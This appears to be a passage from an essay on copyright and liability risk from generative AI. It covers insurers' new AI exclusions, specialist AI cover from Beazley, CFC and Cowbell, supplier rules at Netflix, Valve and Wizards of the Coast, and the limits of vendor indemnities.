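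The definition includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An insurer could argue that this covers a writing assistant that suggested one sentence of the catalogue.

Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reported that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to adopt the ISO forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. These filings show that insurers can use the exclusions widely, but not how many customers have lost cover.

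Insurers are used to losses that happen separately, such as house fires in different towns. If one widely used model repeats the same copyrighted article to ten thousand businesses, they could all make claims at once. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that insurers worry about losses of this kind. An insurer may therefore exclude AI claims even if it thinks any one customer is unlikely to make one.

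### Specialist policies and AI companies' own funds

The law firm Fenwick compares the change to the history of cyber insurance. Ordinary policies once left it unclear whether they covered hacking, until insurers excluded it and sold separate policies for it. AI cover seems to be developing in the same way. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, following a similar move by Beazley.

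In November, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, software that acts on their behalf. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that it covers a company's own losses and other people's claims when an AI tool exceeds its authority, leaks data or produces inaccurate or unsafe output, among other failures. The policy would suit a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier. It less clearly covers a copyright claim over text copied into a catalogue, unless that text counts as unsafe output.

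Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which means that state regulators have not approved its terms and prices in the usual way. If the insurer fails, state guarantee funds normally do not pay its customers' claims. Rosanes (2026) noted in August that no admitted product replaced the cover that the new exclusions remove (*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

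Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. She has a commercial interest in this gap because her company, DLTASKOP, wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk. But her view fits the timing, since the ISO exclusions arrived months before Cowbell's policy.

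The developers themselves have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims, perhaps in a "captive", an insurance company that it would own. OpenAI could then pay claims without an outside insurer, but its investors would still bear the loss.

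### Rules for suppliers in film, games and publishing

Companies that depend on copyright use other protections besides indemnities. In 2025 Netflix published guidance requiring the production companies that make its programmes to tell it how they plan to use generative AI. A set designer's mood board raises few problems, because it never appears on screen. Netflix wants productions to get written approval before using AI for the finished programme, an actor's likeness or another owner's characters. It also tells producers to avoid tools that store or train on material from the production.

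Valve, which runs the Steam games store, turned away some games with AI-generated art in 2023 because the developers could not show that they had the rights to the material behind it. In January 2024 it began accepting most such games if the developer described the AI content and promised that it infringed no one's rights. The developers now carry the risk, since Valve relies on their promises rather than on proof of rights.

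A buyer's ban on AI content is also hard to enforce. In December 2023 Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of *Magic: The Gathering*, told artists not to use generative AI in the card game's finished products. Weeks later players noticed oddities in a promotional picture. The company first insisted that a person had made it, then admitted that an outside supplier's ordinary design software had introduced AI components. Wizards had not knowingly bought any AI art, so it would not have thought to seek an indemnity.

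Book publishers pass the risk to authors. A standard contract makes the author promise that the book is original and agree to cover the publisher's losses if it is not. An author who drafts a chapter on a personal ChatGPT plan and unknowingly includes someone else's paragraph has promised to protect the publisher but has no such promise from OpenAI.

### Whether indemnities answer the objection

Opponents of launching first say that it shifts costs to people who never agreed to bear them. An indemnity answers this objection well for a customer that meets its conditions. It moves the garden centre's possible damages back to the supplier, who has to include them in L, the expected payment in the decision rule. Adobe has openly acknowledged the remaining risk, and Futurism quoted its explanation that "the risk is never zero, hence why we offer indemnification."

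The magazine gains much less from the indemnity. If it sues the garden centre, it may face the supplier's lawyers instead of a small business that would rather settle. It is more likely to collect a judgment, because the supplier is richer, but it still has to find the copied paragraphs, sue and win. If the chatbot has drawn away its readers without copying a sentence, the indemnity pays the magazine nothing.

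The conditions attached to an indemnity may help the magazine more than the money does. A business that keeps Microsoft's filter on to stay covered is less likely to print copied text, and the magazine benefits without hiring a lawyer. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should set similar conditions instead of exclusions.

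An indemnity also protects customers only as far as the company that gives it can pay. If 300 Trellis customers printed the same article and each owed $30,000, Trellis would have to cover $9 million, more than it has in the bank, even before paying its own lawyers. Buyers who understand this will prefer Microsoft or Google to a start-up, so indemnities make launching first easier for the companies that can best afford it. With a training licence, Trellis would have paid the magazine without a lawsuit, and a claim against the 300 customers would have been less likely.
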